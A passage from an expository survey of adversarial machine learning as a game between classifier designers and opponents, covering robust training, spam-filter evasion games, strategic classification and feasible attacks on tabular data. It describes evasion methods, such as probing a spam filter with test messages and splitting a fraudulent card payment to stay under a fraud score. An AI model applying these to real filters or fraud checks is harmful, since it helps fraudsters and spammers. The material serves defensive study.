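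They then repeated the random-deletion tests on spam and on the digits 4 and 7, and their classifier made fewer errors than both FDROP and the SVM. They also tested against a greedy opponent, who removed the most valuable features from each test example until the budget ran out. The SVM did badly against this opponent because it relied on a few features. Greedy deletion is a better test of the game than random deletion, although it can miss the most damaging set when features have different values.

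### Robustness as a penalty on weights

Researchers penalised classifiers' weights long before they trained classifiers against opponents. These penalties, called regularisation, are usually meant to stop a classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, prove that for a linear classifier, adding a penalty can be exactly equivalent to training against an opponent who perturbs the features.

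Their player has a single budget c for the whole training set. The player can spread small changes over many examples or make one large change, as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most c. Suppose also that no linear classifier gets every training example right. Then, for any weights w,

worst total hinge loss = ordinary total hinge loss + c‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the most that a change of size 1 can reduce a margin.

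The player can add at most c‖w‖ to the total loss, because each unit of the budget can reduce a margin by at most ‖w‖, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls. The player can add exactly that much by using the whole budget on one misclassified example. Its hinge loss is already positive, so every further fall in its margin adds the same amount to the loss.

The penalty depends on how we measure the size of a change. The last two columns show how much a change of size 1 can reduce the margin for the two sets of weights in the deletion example.

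| Measure of the change | ‖w‖ | Weights 1.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Three weights of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | largest weight | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| L2 | square root of the sum of squares | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| L-infinity | sum of the weights' sizes | 2.0 | 2.0 |

An adversary with an L1 limit on its total change does the most damage by changing only the feature with the largest weight, so spreading weight across features helps the classifier. Deletion is similar because it changes a few features a lot. An adversary with an L-infinity limit can change every feature at once, so spreading the same total weight doesn't help. Training against this adversary penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse classifiers. Training against small changes to every feature may therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to losing one feature.

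The deletion game doesn't reduce to a simple penalty like this, because its player can delete K features from every example. An example with a large margin can lose some of it without increasing the loss, so the extra loss depends on the data as well as the weights. Xu and colleagues also require that the opposite of any permitted change be permitted, whereas deletion only moves a value towards zero. If their player could change each of m examples by up to c, instead of dividing a total of c among them, the penalty could be as large as mc‖w‖, which they consider overly conservative.

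### Decision trees

A decision tree sends an input through a series of tests, such as "is income at most $40,000?", until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a prediction. The tree has no weights to spread. A tiny change to a feature can send the input down the other branch if the feature's value is close to the test's threshold. Standard training builds the tree one test at a time, each time picking the test that most reduces the loss on the training examples.

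Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *Treant*, change how training chooses each test. For a proposed test, they divide the training examples into three groups. Some go left whatever the perturbing player does, some always go right, and the player can send the rest either way. The loss to minimise is

the loss of the left group + the loss of the right group + for each remaining example, the larger of its losses on the two sides.

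With 20 examples in the last group, the player has about a million ways to assign them to branches. With the formula, there is no need to check them all, because each example's worst branch depends only on the two predictions. For the usual losses, choosing these predictions is a convex problem, so standard methods can solve it.

The paper's example has seven training inputs with target values −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and the loss is squared error. The first test sends the first three inputs left and the other four right, but the player can push the input with target 0 to the right. Ordinary training gives predictions of −1 on the left and 2 on the right, for a loss of 2, which the player can raise to 5. Training with the new formula gives predictions of about −1.5 and 1.6, which lowers the worst loss to 3.7.

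Adding another test can undo this protection. Suppose we split the right branch using a feature that the player can't change. If the player moves the input with target 0 to the right, it now lands in a new leaf that predicts 1, where its loss is only 1. The player therefore prefers to leave it on the left, where its loss is 2.25. The worst total loss becomes 3.75, so the larger tree is slightly worse than the smaller one.

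Calzavara and colleagues prevent this by requiring the player's earlier choice of branch to remain a best choice as the tree grows. In the example, the new leaf must predict 1.5 instead of 1, which makes the input's loss 2.25 on both sides. The worst total loss then falls to 3.0.

In the experiments, the player changes features according to rules, and each change uses a set number of units. In census data, for example, adding up to $2,000 to someone's capital gains uses 50 units, and adding up to four working hours a week uses 100. The units only limit which changes the player can make. The payoff is still the classifier's loss, so the game remains zero-sum.

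The experiments compared forests, in which many trees vote, with two earlier defences. The table shows the results when both training and testing used the largest budget. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Adversarial boosting | Robust trees | Treant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
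| Wine quality | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Credit card default | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

These attacks came from an exhaustive search, whereas the FDROP tests deleted features at random. A forest has a finite number of thresholds, so the program was able to check every change that could affect the prediction. Treant's advantage was largest against strong attackers, but adversarial boosting scored slightly higher on the census and wine data when the attack budget was smallest.

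### Why taking turns can fail

All the methods so far build the perturbing player's reply into the builder's problem. The players can instead take turns, which may seem simpler. The perturbing player finds the worst changes against the current classifier, the builder retrains on the changed examples, and they repeat. This is the idea behind adversarial training. According to *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, it is the most common defence for tabular data, and 18 studies use it or a variant. *DeepTrust* (2025) adapts a fast version to Android malware detection, where every feature is either 0 or 1.

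*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier. In their data model, the label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals the label with probability p and is its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features has an average of +μ when the label is +1 and −μ when it is −1. The perturbing player can move every feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if μ is no greater than ε, because the player can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label.

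Suppose μ = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, and the classifier gives such a feature a positive weight. The player lowers the feature by 0.02 in the positive class and raises it by 0.02 in the negative class. Its average in the positive class is now −0.01, so retraining gives it a negative weight. The player then shifts the original feature the other way, to an average of 0.03 in the positive class, and the next classifier gives it a positive weight again. The spammer and the filter designer would keep switching between "free" and "pills" in the same way.

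Balcan and colleagues prove that on each round, the weight of a non-robust feature either changes sign or becomes zero. They then give conditions under which the weights never converge, including an ε more than twice as large as every μ, many non-robust features and a strong enough penalty on the weights.

The game has a Nash equilibrium. The perturbing player moves each non-robust feature by exactly its average, 0.01 in the example, so that the average becomes zero in both classes. The builder then gains nothing from the feature and gives it no weight. Because the classifier doesn't use the feature, the perturbing player has no reason to move it further. Every equilibrium of this game provably has the same classifier, with zero weight on all non-robust features.

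The builder can find a robust classifier without taking turns. Against a linear classifier, the worst change moves every feature by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. The builder therefore minimises the average of

[1 − margin + ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)]₊

plus the usual penalty on squared weights. This has the same L1 term as the L-infinity player in Xu and colleagues' theorem, but inside the hinge loss, because each example has its own budget.

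Balcan and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data with p = 0.7 and about 2,000 non-robust features, using the same μ and ε as above. Taking turns produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. Solving the minimax problem directly gave 70% accuracy on both. The average of the 2,000 weak features predicts the label almost perfectly until an opponent shifts all of them past zero. The first feature predicts the label correctly only 70% of the time, but a change of 0.02 can't reverse it.

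The gap was similar for linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. When each pixel could change by about a quarter of its range, the direct method reached around 80% accuracy under attack after ten rounds, while the turn-taking method reached 20%. When pixels could change by half their range, both methods fell to 0%.

In these experiments, the builder normally took five small training steps between the player's replies. With only one step, the two methods performed about equally well, which Balcan and colleagues call surprising. This happens because the best direction for the first small step is the same whether the builder holds the player's current reply fixed or accounts for how it will change, so taking one step at a time is equivalent to the direct method. Problems arise when the builder keeps adapting to a reply that is already out of date. The theorem is therefore a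 warning about complete best replies and doesn't imply that adversarial training always fails in practice. Its proof also depends on a linear classifier and on features that are independent given the label.

### Does planning for the worst waste accuracy?

One objection to this training is that it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, even though most inputs don't come from an opponent. In the artificial data of Balcan and colleagues, the robust classifier is 30 percentage points less accurate on unaltered inputs than the fragile one. If an opponent attacks fewer than 30% of inputs, the fragile classifier makes fewer mistakes overall.

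The drop in accuracy comes from giving up features that are useful but easy to change. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) shows that when the loss is linear in the features, the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is due entirely to non-robust features. Replacing them with equally informative robust ones would remove the trade-off, but such replacements may be hard to find, and sometimes none exist.

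*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) analyses a related problem, in which the classifier is chosen for its performance on the worst-off group of examples rather than against a player who perturbs the features. There are two groups. One feature points to the correct label in both, while another, called spurious, points to it in one group and away from it in the other. The linear classifier with the lowest error in its worse group gives the spurious feature no weight.

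Suppose each feature has an average strength of 1 and random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that weights both features equally is wrong on 8% of the first group and 50% of the second, while one that ignores the spurious feature is wrong on 16% of each. If 90% of examples belong to the first group, ignoring the feature raises the overall error from 12% to 16%. Whether that increase is worth accepting depends on who is in the second group and how much a mistake harms them.

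Dropping a feature isn't always the best response to an opponent. In one example in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026), the best linear classifier keeps using a spurious feature while the permitted change is small, and abruptly drops it once the change exceeds one third. A builder who overestimates the opponent could therefore drop a feature that was still worth using.

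The objection is weaker when training data are scarce. After training on only 50 SpamBase emails, FDROP did better than the SVM on unaltered emails, perhaps because training for deleted features kept it from relying on chance patterns in such a small sample. Treant lost only a little accuracy when nobody attacked.

A builder can also plan for a weaker opponent. Setting K to 0 in the deletion game gives an ordinary SVM, and K = 25 worked well against 50 random deletions. Treant's forests did almost as well against the largest budget when trained on a much smaller one. This approach can fail, however, as it did for the home-loan models in the previous section, which gave little protection against an attacker with a far larger budget than the defender had assumed.

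## What changes when the opponent has costs and aims of its own?

In a minimax game, the perturbing player deletes or alters features only to increase the classifier's loss. Real opponents usually have other aims. A spammer wants to sell medicines, so an edit that gets an email past the filter but ruins the sales pitch is worthless. The spammer also gains nothing when the filter blocks an important business letter, which is the designer's worst mistake. A designer who prepares for harm that nobody has a reason to cause may give up accuracy without any benefit. Giving the two players separate payoffs avoids this, but the designer then has to know the opponent's aims and costs.

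As in the Treant experiments, limiting the opponent doesn't by itself stop one player's gain from being the other's loss. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, caps the average size of the spammer's changes instead of giving them a cost, and the game is still zero-sum. That changes when the spammer can weigh the cost of an edit against the gain and decide not to make it.

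### Two sets of payoffs

In the game of Dalvi and colleagues, the designer's payoff for an email depends on what the email is and what the filter does with it, minus the cost of measuring its features. (Measuring words costs almost nothing, but in counter-terrorism it may take many staff and expensive equipment.) The spammer receives a payoff when spam gets through, minus the change cost of every feature altered. The spammer can alter only spam. The experiments used these values:

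| | Spam blocked | Spam delivered | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 1 | −1 | 1 | −10, −100 or −1,000 |
| Spammer | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Finding a Nash equilibrium of this game is usually impractical. A filter that checks for five words can distinguish 32 kinds of email and may block or deliver each kind, so there are 2^32 possible filters, more than four billion. Each extra word squares that number. Dalvi and colleagues state that an equilibrium always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every possible email. They leave the general case open and let the players move in turn, starting with a filter trained on untampered mail.

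### The spammer's cheapest change

The first filter is naive Bayes, which estimates how common each word is in spam and in legitimate mail and treats the words as independent. Each word adds to the email's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the email is spam to the probability that it is legitimate. A word four times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds ln 4, or about 1.39.

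The designer's payoffs determine the threshold for blocking an email. If blocking a legitimate email has a payoff of −10, the filter should block an email only when it is more than (1 + 10) ÷ (1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, which is a spam probability of about 85%. If the payoff is −1,000, the ratio rises to 500.5 and the probability to 99.8%.

The amount by which an email's log-odds exceed the threshold is its gap. The spammer has to close the gap as cheaply as possible. Let δ_j be 1 if the spammer makes change j and 0 otherwise, let g_j be the log-odds that the change removes, and let W_j be its cost. The spammer's problem is to

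minimise W₁δ₁ + W₂δ₂ + …, such that g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … ≥ gap,

with at most one new value for each feature. This is an integer program, because the spammer can't make half a change.

Suppose an email has to lose 2.0 in log-odds, and three changes are available.

| Change | Log-odds removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 3 |
| B | 1.2 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 |

No single change is enough. A and B together remove 2.7 at a cost of 4, and A and C remove 2.4 at the same cost. B and C remove 2.1 at a cost of 2. This is the lowest-cost solution, but a spammer who started with the most powerful change would miss it.

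With many features there are too many combinations to list, and the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to a grid and build up the answer one feature at a time. In the example, a spammer who leaves C unchanged has to remove the full 2.0 through A and B, at a cost of 4. Changing C costs 1 and leaves only 1.1 to remove, which the spammer can do by changing B for another 1, so this option costs 2 in total. The program stores each intermediate answer to avoid computing it again.

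The spammer makes the changes only if they cost less than success is worth. The changes cost 2, so if delivery is worth 3, the spammer makes them and gains 1. If delivery is worth 1.5, the spammer leaves the email alone and the filter blocks it. A quick test can settle this without a search. To spend less than 1.5, the spammer would have to remove more than 2.0 ÷ 1.5 = 1.33 per unit of cost, but the best change available, B, removes only 1.2.

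### The designer's reply

The designer now works out what spam will look like after the spammer has altered it. Legitimate mail and the overall share of spam stay the same. Only the probability that a spam email takes the form of a particular email x′ changes. The new probability is the sum of the old probabilities of all the spam emails the spammer would turn into x′, plus the old probability of x′ itself if the spammer would leave it unchanged.

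Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a certain email makes up 0.1% of legitimate mail and 0.01% of untampered spam. A naive Bayes filter delivers it. But if it is also the cheapest disguise for another 1% of spam, it makes up 1.01% of spam after tampering, and a copy of it is about ten times as likely to be spam as legitimate. The filter should then block it if the penalty for blocking legitimate mail is 10, but not if the penalty is 100.

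The new filter delivers emails that look like spam but would have been easy to disguise, on the assumption that a rational spammer would have disguised them. Dalvi and colleagues observe that the spammer's tampering can help the designer block fewer legitimate emails. They don't discuss the risk that a spammer who alters nothing would get such emails through.

They tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one scenario, the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words at a cost of 1 each. In another, it could add up to 200 characters at a cost of 0.1 each. In a third, it could replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through when the penalty for blocking legitimate mail was 10.

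| Spammer's method | Naive Bayes | Designer's reply |
|---|---|---|
| no changes | 94 | not reported |
| adding words | 481 | 93 |
| adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer added words, every spam message got past naive Bayes, and the designer's reply restored nearly all of the lost detection. Naive Bayes also blocked two legitimate messages, while the designer's reply blocked one in the synonym scenario and none in the others. These counts give the designer an average payoff per message of 0.93 before tampering, 0.66 when the spammer adds words, and 0.94 after the reply. On a second collection, in which more than half the messages were spam, tampering made the average payoff of naive Bayes negative.

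The reply did so well partly because the designer knew exactly how the simulated spammer would behave. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep adapting, the designer's payoff kept alternating between two values, for much the same reason that taking turns failed in the previous section. The retrained filter treats the added words as signs of spam, so the spammer drops them, and they become typical of legitimate mail again.

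### What if each side has to guess?

Dalvi and colleagues assume that both players know all of each other's costs and payoffs, though they admit that in practice each can only make a rough guess. The example with changes A, B and C shows how a wrong guess can matter. Suppose the designer thinks that delivery is worth 3 to the spammer when it is really worth 1.5. The designer expects a disguise, so the new filter delivers the undisguised email. The spammer has decided that a disguise would cost more than delivery is worth, so he sends the email undisguised and it gets through.

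Gallego Alcalá (2021), in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning*, considers such common knowledge unrealistic in security and proposes a Bayesian alternative, adversarial risk analysis, which treats the opponent's decisions as uncertain. In the example, a designer who thought there was even a moderate chance that the email would arrive undisguised might keep blocking it.

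Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, object that attackers rarely know the classifier they are trying to evade. They ask how many test messages a spammer would need to send to find a low-cost way to disguise spam so that the filter delivers it. They assume the spammer starts with one email that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, knows the cost of each change, and can see whether the filter blocks any new message.

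If a classifier is linear and its features can take any numerical value, the spammer can learn almost everything about it. The spammer changes the blocked email's features one at a time to match the delivered email. At some point the decision must flip, and the versions just before and after that change lie on opposite sides of the boundary. The spammer uses them to close in on the boundary, then measures how far each of the other features has to move to cross it. A feature with twice the weight needs to move only half as far. The lowest-cost attack changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

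Words are harder, because they are either present or absent. Just finding out whether a given word can ever affect the decision is an NP-complete problem. But the spammer doesn't need to know every weight. If every change costs the same, the following procedure finds a disguise that costs at most twice the minimum:

1. Start from the email that the filter delivers, and list its differences from the ideal sales pitch.
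2. Undo any difference that isn't needed to get the email delivered.
3. Replace two differences with a single new one wherever the filter still delivers the result.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

If some other disguise needed fewer than half as many changes, at least one of its changes would have a larger effect than two of the current ones combined. Step 3 would then have replaced those two with that one, so the procedure could not have stopped.

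Lowd and Meek tried a faster version on two linear classifiers trained to filter spam using 500,000 Hotmail messages, one with naive Bayes and the other with maximum entropy. The spammer did not know the filters' roughly 290,000 features and worked from lists of ordinary English words. Lowd and Meek ran each combination 1,000 times.

| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median test messages | Most test messages |
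|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

More than half of the disguises cost at most 17% more than the minimum, and none cost over 50% more. These figures exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the spammer never found a first word that flipped the decision. Lowd and Meek think most of those failures would disappear if the spammer tried a different pair of emails.

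The maximum entropy filter had more large weights, so a few words were enough to get a message past it. This fits the earlier argument for classifiers that spread their weight over many features. If we borrow the payoff of 20 from Dalvi and colleagues and subtract 1 for each word, the typical disguise made from common words would be worthwhile against the maximum entropy filter but not against naive Bayes. Sending test messages is also risky, because a provider might notice 10,000 of them or retrain the filter before the spammer has finished. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what a spammer learns today will still be useful tomorrow.

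### Who moves first?

A spammer who can test a filter moves second, but not every opponent can do this. Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012), describes three kinds of spam filtering that differ in who has to commit first.

| Where the filter runs | Who knows what | What the designer should do |
|---|---|---|
| on outgoing mail, where a wrong guess can get the sender's account blocked | neither side sees the other's move in time | play a Nash equilibrium |
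| on users' computers, with regular updates | the sender can study each release | allow for the sender's best reply (a Stackelberg game) |
| on the provider's server, for incoming mail | the designer sees new mail, without labels, before choosing the filter | adapt the filter to the mail that has arrived |

In these games, a learner chooses a classifier's weights, and a "data generator" chooses how to alter the examples. The data generator stands for all senders, honest and dishonest. The learner minimizes its loss on the altered examples plus a penalty on the weights. The generator minimizes its own loss, which need not be the opposite of the learner's, plus a penalty for moving the examples from their original positions.

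Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, study the case in which the learner and its opponent move at the same time. They argue that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if the players actually move simultaneously, know each other's costs and possible moves, and minimise their own costs, and if the game has exactly one equilibrium.

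At least one equilibrium exists if both losses are smooth and convex, both penalties are smooth and strongly convex (they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount), and each player's possible moves form a closed, bounded and convex set. There can still be several equilibria, as an invented example shows. The learner chooses a weight w and the senders choose a feature value x, both between −1 and 1. The learner's cost is ½w² − 2wx and the senders' cost is ½x² − 2wx. Both sides do well if w and x have the same sign, much as honest senders and a filter both benefit from agreeing on a marker for legitimate mail. There are equilibria with both values at 1, both at −1 and both at 0, and in each of the first two, both sides have a cost of −1.5. But if the learner plays 1 and the senders play −1, each side has a cost of 2.5.

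A matrix records how the slope of each player's cost changes when either player moves. There is only one equilibrium if weighting each player's part of this matrix by a suitable positive constant makes it positive definite for every pair of moves. Roughly, each player's own move must affect the slope of its cost more than the other player's move does. In the example, the learner can meet this condition by making its penalty on w more than four times as large, which leaves only the equilibrium at 0.

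*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had already claimed conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof split the matrix into a sum of two matrices, showed that the eigenvalues of each had positive real parts, and concluded that the same was true of the sum, which doesn't follow. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 10), (0, 1) and (1, 0), (10, 1) have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 12 and −8. The 2012 paper withdraws the old proof and derives new conditions.

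The Stackelberg version includes the zero-sum games of the previous section as a special case. The learner's problem contains the generator's problem, and Brückner derives a relaxed version that is easier to solve. Moving first can help the learner. In the example with w and x, a learner who openly commits to w = 1 can count on the senders choosing x = 1, which removes the risk of a mismatch. But in the first section's game with "free" and "pills", the designer did worse by committing first.

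### Why choose a classifier at random?

A defence that deters attackers may not be worth keeping once they have gone. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) consider a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. Training it against attacks lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%. They calculate that the undefended network makes fewer mistakes overall if attackers alter less than about 17% of the images.

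The attacker in this game pays for each attempt and can choose not to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attempt costs 0.5 and a success earns 1. If attacks succeed 95% of the time against an undefended network and 40% of the time against a defended one, the attacker gains 0.45 per attempt against the undefended network and loses 0.10 against the defended one. If the owner always uses the defended network, the attacks stop. The owner would then prefer the undefended network, which is more accurate on unaltered images, and the attacks would start again. If the undefended network is 95% accurate on those images and the defended one is 87% accurate, then in equilibrium the owner uses the defended network 82% of the time and the attacker alters about 13% of all images.

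Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, derive the defender's best random mixture when it can choose among all possible classifiers. The attacker chooses a pattern of behaviour that carries a reward, and incurs a fixed penalty if the classifier flags it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also incurs a penalty for every false alarm. They prove that the defender needs to consider only threshold rules, which flag any behaviour with a reward above some level, and that the defender should usually choose the threshold at random.

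For example, suppose an app store wants to remove apps that trick users into clicking on ads. An app can earn 1, 2 or 3 units from clicks before the store reviews it. Twenty percent of apps are malicious, removal costs a malicious app 4 units of future income, and removing an honest app costs the store 1.5. At equilibrium, the store never flags an app earning 1, and flags those earning 2 and 3 with the following probabilities.

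| Earnings | Share of honest apps | Share of malicious apps | Chance of removal | Malicious app's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 25% | 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 15% | 50% | 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 |

The chance of removal rises just fast enough to cancel out the extra earnings, so a malicious app gains nothing by trying to earn more. Among apps earning 2 or 3, malicious ones choose the two levels in the same 3:1 proportion as honest ones. If malicious apps chose 3 more often, the store would do better to flag every app earning 3.

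The store loses more if it uses a fixed rule that the malicious app knows. Its average loss per malicious app, including false alarms, is 3 if it never flags anything, 2.6 if it always flags apps earning 3, and 3.4 if it flags apps earning 2 or more, compared with 1.75 under the random threshold. A fixed rule either lets the app cheat profitably at some level without risk or removes too many honest apps. The random threshold makes cheating at the higher levels risky while removing far fewer honest apps than a strict rule would.

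The game isn't zero-sum only because the defender's payoff also includes the cost of false alarms, which the attacker's choice doesn't affect. Each player's best replies are therefore the same as in a certain zero-sum game, which makes the equilibria much easier to compute. This depends on the attacker keeping the reward even when caught. Dritsoula and colleagues consider this realistic for malicious apps and fake news, where the harm happens before anyone reacts, but not for ordinary spam filtering, because a blocked email earns the spammer nothing. The attacker's cost of being detected also has to be the same for every attack. Tax fraud doesn't fit, because the fine usually depends on the amount hidden.

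### When honest people change their features too

Applicants for loans or jobs, like the spammers and cheats discussed so far, have reasons to change their features. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues gave this problem its usual name in a 2016 paper, *Strategic Classification*. The problem is a Stackelberg game in which an institution announces a classifier and people then change their features if a better decision is worth the cost. Unlike in the spam game, people who deserve a favourable decision may also change their features.

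Suppose a bank scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and those with an original score of at least 60 will repay while the rest won't. Applicants can raise their scores for $100 a point, perhaps by paying a consultant, but this doesn't make them any more likely to repay. A loan is worth $1,000 to each of them, so nobody will buy more than ten points. If the bank announces a threshold of 60, everyone with an original score of 50 or more can get a loan. If it announces 70, only applicants who start at 60 or more can reach the threshold, so the bank lends to everyone who will repay and nobody else.

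The bank's accuracy comes at the applicants' expense. Someone who starts at 63 would have qualified honestly but now has to pay $700 for seven useless points. An equally reliable applicant who doesn't know about the consultants, or refuses to use them, gets no loan. The shifted threshold also depends on everyone facing the same costs. If some applicants can buy points for $50 each, and so gain 20 points, no single threshold is right for both groups. A threshold of 70 lets in those applicants from a score of 50, while a threshold of 80 keeps out reliable applicants who start between 60 and 69 and have to pay full price.

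All of this assumes that buying points is gaming, meaning that it changes the feature without changing the applicant's ability to repay. Now suppose the $100 pays off debt, and an applicant who reaches 60 this way becomes able to repay. With a threshold of 60, everyone who starts at 50 or more ends up with at least 60 and repays. With a threshold of 70, applicants who start between 50 and 59 have no reason to improve, and the bank loses customers who would have become reliable. The best threshold is therefore different when buying points is real improvement rather than gaming, even though the scores, prices and incentives are the same.

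The bank may not be able to tell from past loan records which case it is in. The records can show that people with high scores repay more often, but not whether raising someone's score would make that person more likely to repay. To answer that causal question, the bank might need an experiment or detailed knowledge of how the score works. Even with the answer, the bank would still have to decide which features to use, because a spurious feature can be worth keeping if people can change it only a little, as in an example in the previous section.

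### Do real opponents play the equilibrium?

There is good evidence that opponents adapt, as the early spammers did. Dritsoula and colleagues cite a study in which attack detection failed most often because attackers adjusted their behaviour. It is much less clear whether opponents adapt in the way an equilibrium predicts. Dalvi and colleagues describe the assumption that opponents play optimally as "highly unrealistic", and the spammer in their experiments was a program that solved the designer's own model of the problem.

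The best evidence for these games comes from filters tested on real email. Brückner and colleagues compared filters based on Nash equilibria with standard ones on several collections of email, including one from an email provider, and Brückner reports that both the Nash and the Stackelberg filters outperformed the alternatives in most cases. This suggests, though only indirectly, that the games describe part of how spam changes. A filter could benefit from being trained for roughly the right changes even if no spammer had calculated a best reply. A more direct test would estimate spammers' costs and check whether spammers leave emails unchanged when disguising them is too expensive.

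How much this matters depends on the game. The random threshold of Dritsoula and colleagues also maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, so in the app store example the store's average loss per malicious app is at most 1.75, however the app behaves. The filter of Dalvi and colleagues has no such guarantee, since a spammer who doesn't disguise an email can get it delivered.

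## Which feature changes can a real opponent make?

A spammer edits an email, and the filter computes the feature values of the edited version. Most of the games so far leave out the email and let the perturbing player set the values directly. That player can choose values that no readable email has. Suppose a filter records how many words an email contains and whether "free", "pills", "meeting" and "invoice" are among them. The player could set the word count to 2 and mark all four words as present.

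### Objects and their feature values

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of possible lists of values the feature space. A feature mapping φ gives each object z its feature values x = φ(z). Going from the values back to an object is easy for photographs, because anyone who can edit a picture can give each pixel any colour, but it is usually hard for emails and programs. Many emails share the same feature values, since a list of the words present leaves out their order, and many lists of values match no email.

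A change is feasible if the new values belong to an object that the opponent could actually produce and use. Pierazzi and colleagues identify four kinds of limit on such objects:

- **Available transformations.** The opponent may be able to add text to a document but not to remove any.
- **Preserved semantics.** The edited object still has to do its job, so the spam must still advertise the medicines.
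- **Plausibility.** A person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The edit has to survive whatever the system does before it classifies the object. Compressing a photograph, for instance, can wipe out a faint perturbation.

Editing an object to meet these limits often changes other features unintentionally. An opponent who wants the values x + δ ends up with x + δ + η, where η is the side effects. These side effects can make the classifier more or less likely to flag the object, and when the object is software, the opponent usually can't calculate them in advance.

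Let Ω be the set of changes that a feature-space game permits. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if Ω contains a change that fools the classifier. Their proof relies on deriving Ω from the limits on real objects, so that it includes every change those limits allow. A change in Ω that fools the classifier does not guarantee a real attack, because there may be no usable object with the new feature values. It does guarantee one if the opponent knows how to produce every change in Ω by editing the object, as with pixels, although an attack requires only one successful change that the opponent can produce.

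### One payment and four kinds of constraint

Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card to buy four items at $45 each, with a $20 delivery charge. The bank's record gives the age of the customer's account, the number of payments already made that day, the number of items, the price of the goods, the delivery charge and the total. The table shows some changes to this record that a norm ball could allow but no real payment could produce.

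| Field | Real value | Impossible value | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of account | 12 days | 40 days | fixed: nobody can backdate the account |
| Payments already made today | 3 | 2 | one-way: the number can only rise |
| Items | 4 | 3.5 | whole number |
| Total | $200 | $150, with goods still $180 and delivery still $20 | relation: the total equals goods plus delivery |

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* sorts constraints in nearly the same way, into fixed features, upper and lower limits, types such as whole numbers or categories, and relations between features. Its rules express a one-way change by referring to the feature's original value. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) writes constraints as inequalities of the form g(x) ≤ b and looks for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that satisfies them all and fools the classifier. In this form, the rule that the total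 equals goods plus delivery needs two inequalities, total − goods − delivery ≤ 0 and goods + delivery − total ≤ 0.

These constraints can determine whether an attack exists. Suppose the bank's classifier gives a payment one point for every $20 of its total and two points for every earlier payment that day, and blocks any payment with more than 12 points. The fraudster's payment gets 10 points for its total and 6 for earlier payments, so it is blocked with 16. A player in feature space can lower the total to $120, which reduces the score to 12 and gets the payment through.

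The fraudster still wants all four items, so the only way to lower the total is to split the order. Each extra payment adds a delivery charge and raises the count for the next payment. Pierazzi and colleagues call such changes side effects. The first payment, for two items, gets through with 5.5 + 6 = 11.5 points, and the second, for one item, gets through with 3.25 + 8 = 11.25. A third payment, for the last item, would have 3.25 + 10 = 13.25 points, so the bank blocks it.

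If the game ignored the whole-number constraint, the player could buy $100, $60 and $20 worth of goods in three payments, which come to $120, $80 and $40 with delivery. Each payment would have exactly 12 points, so the whole order would get through. This attack requires buying fractions of an item.

### Words that have substitutes

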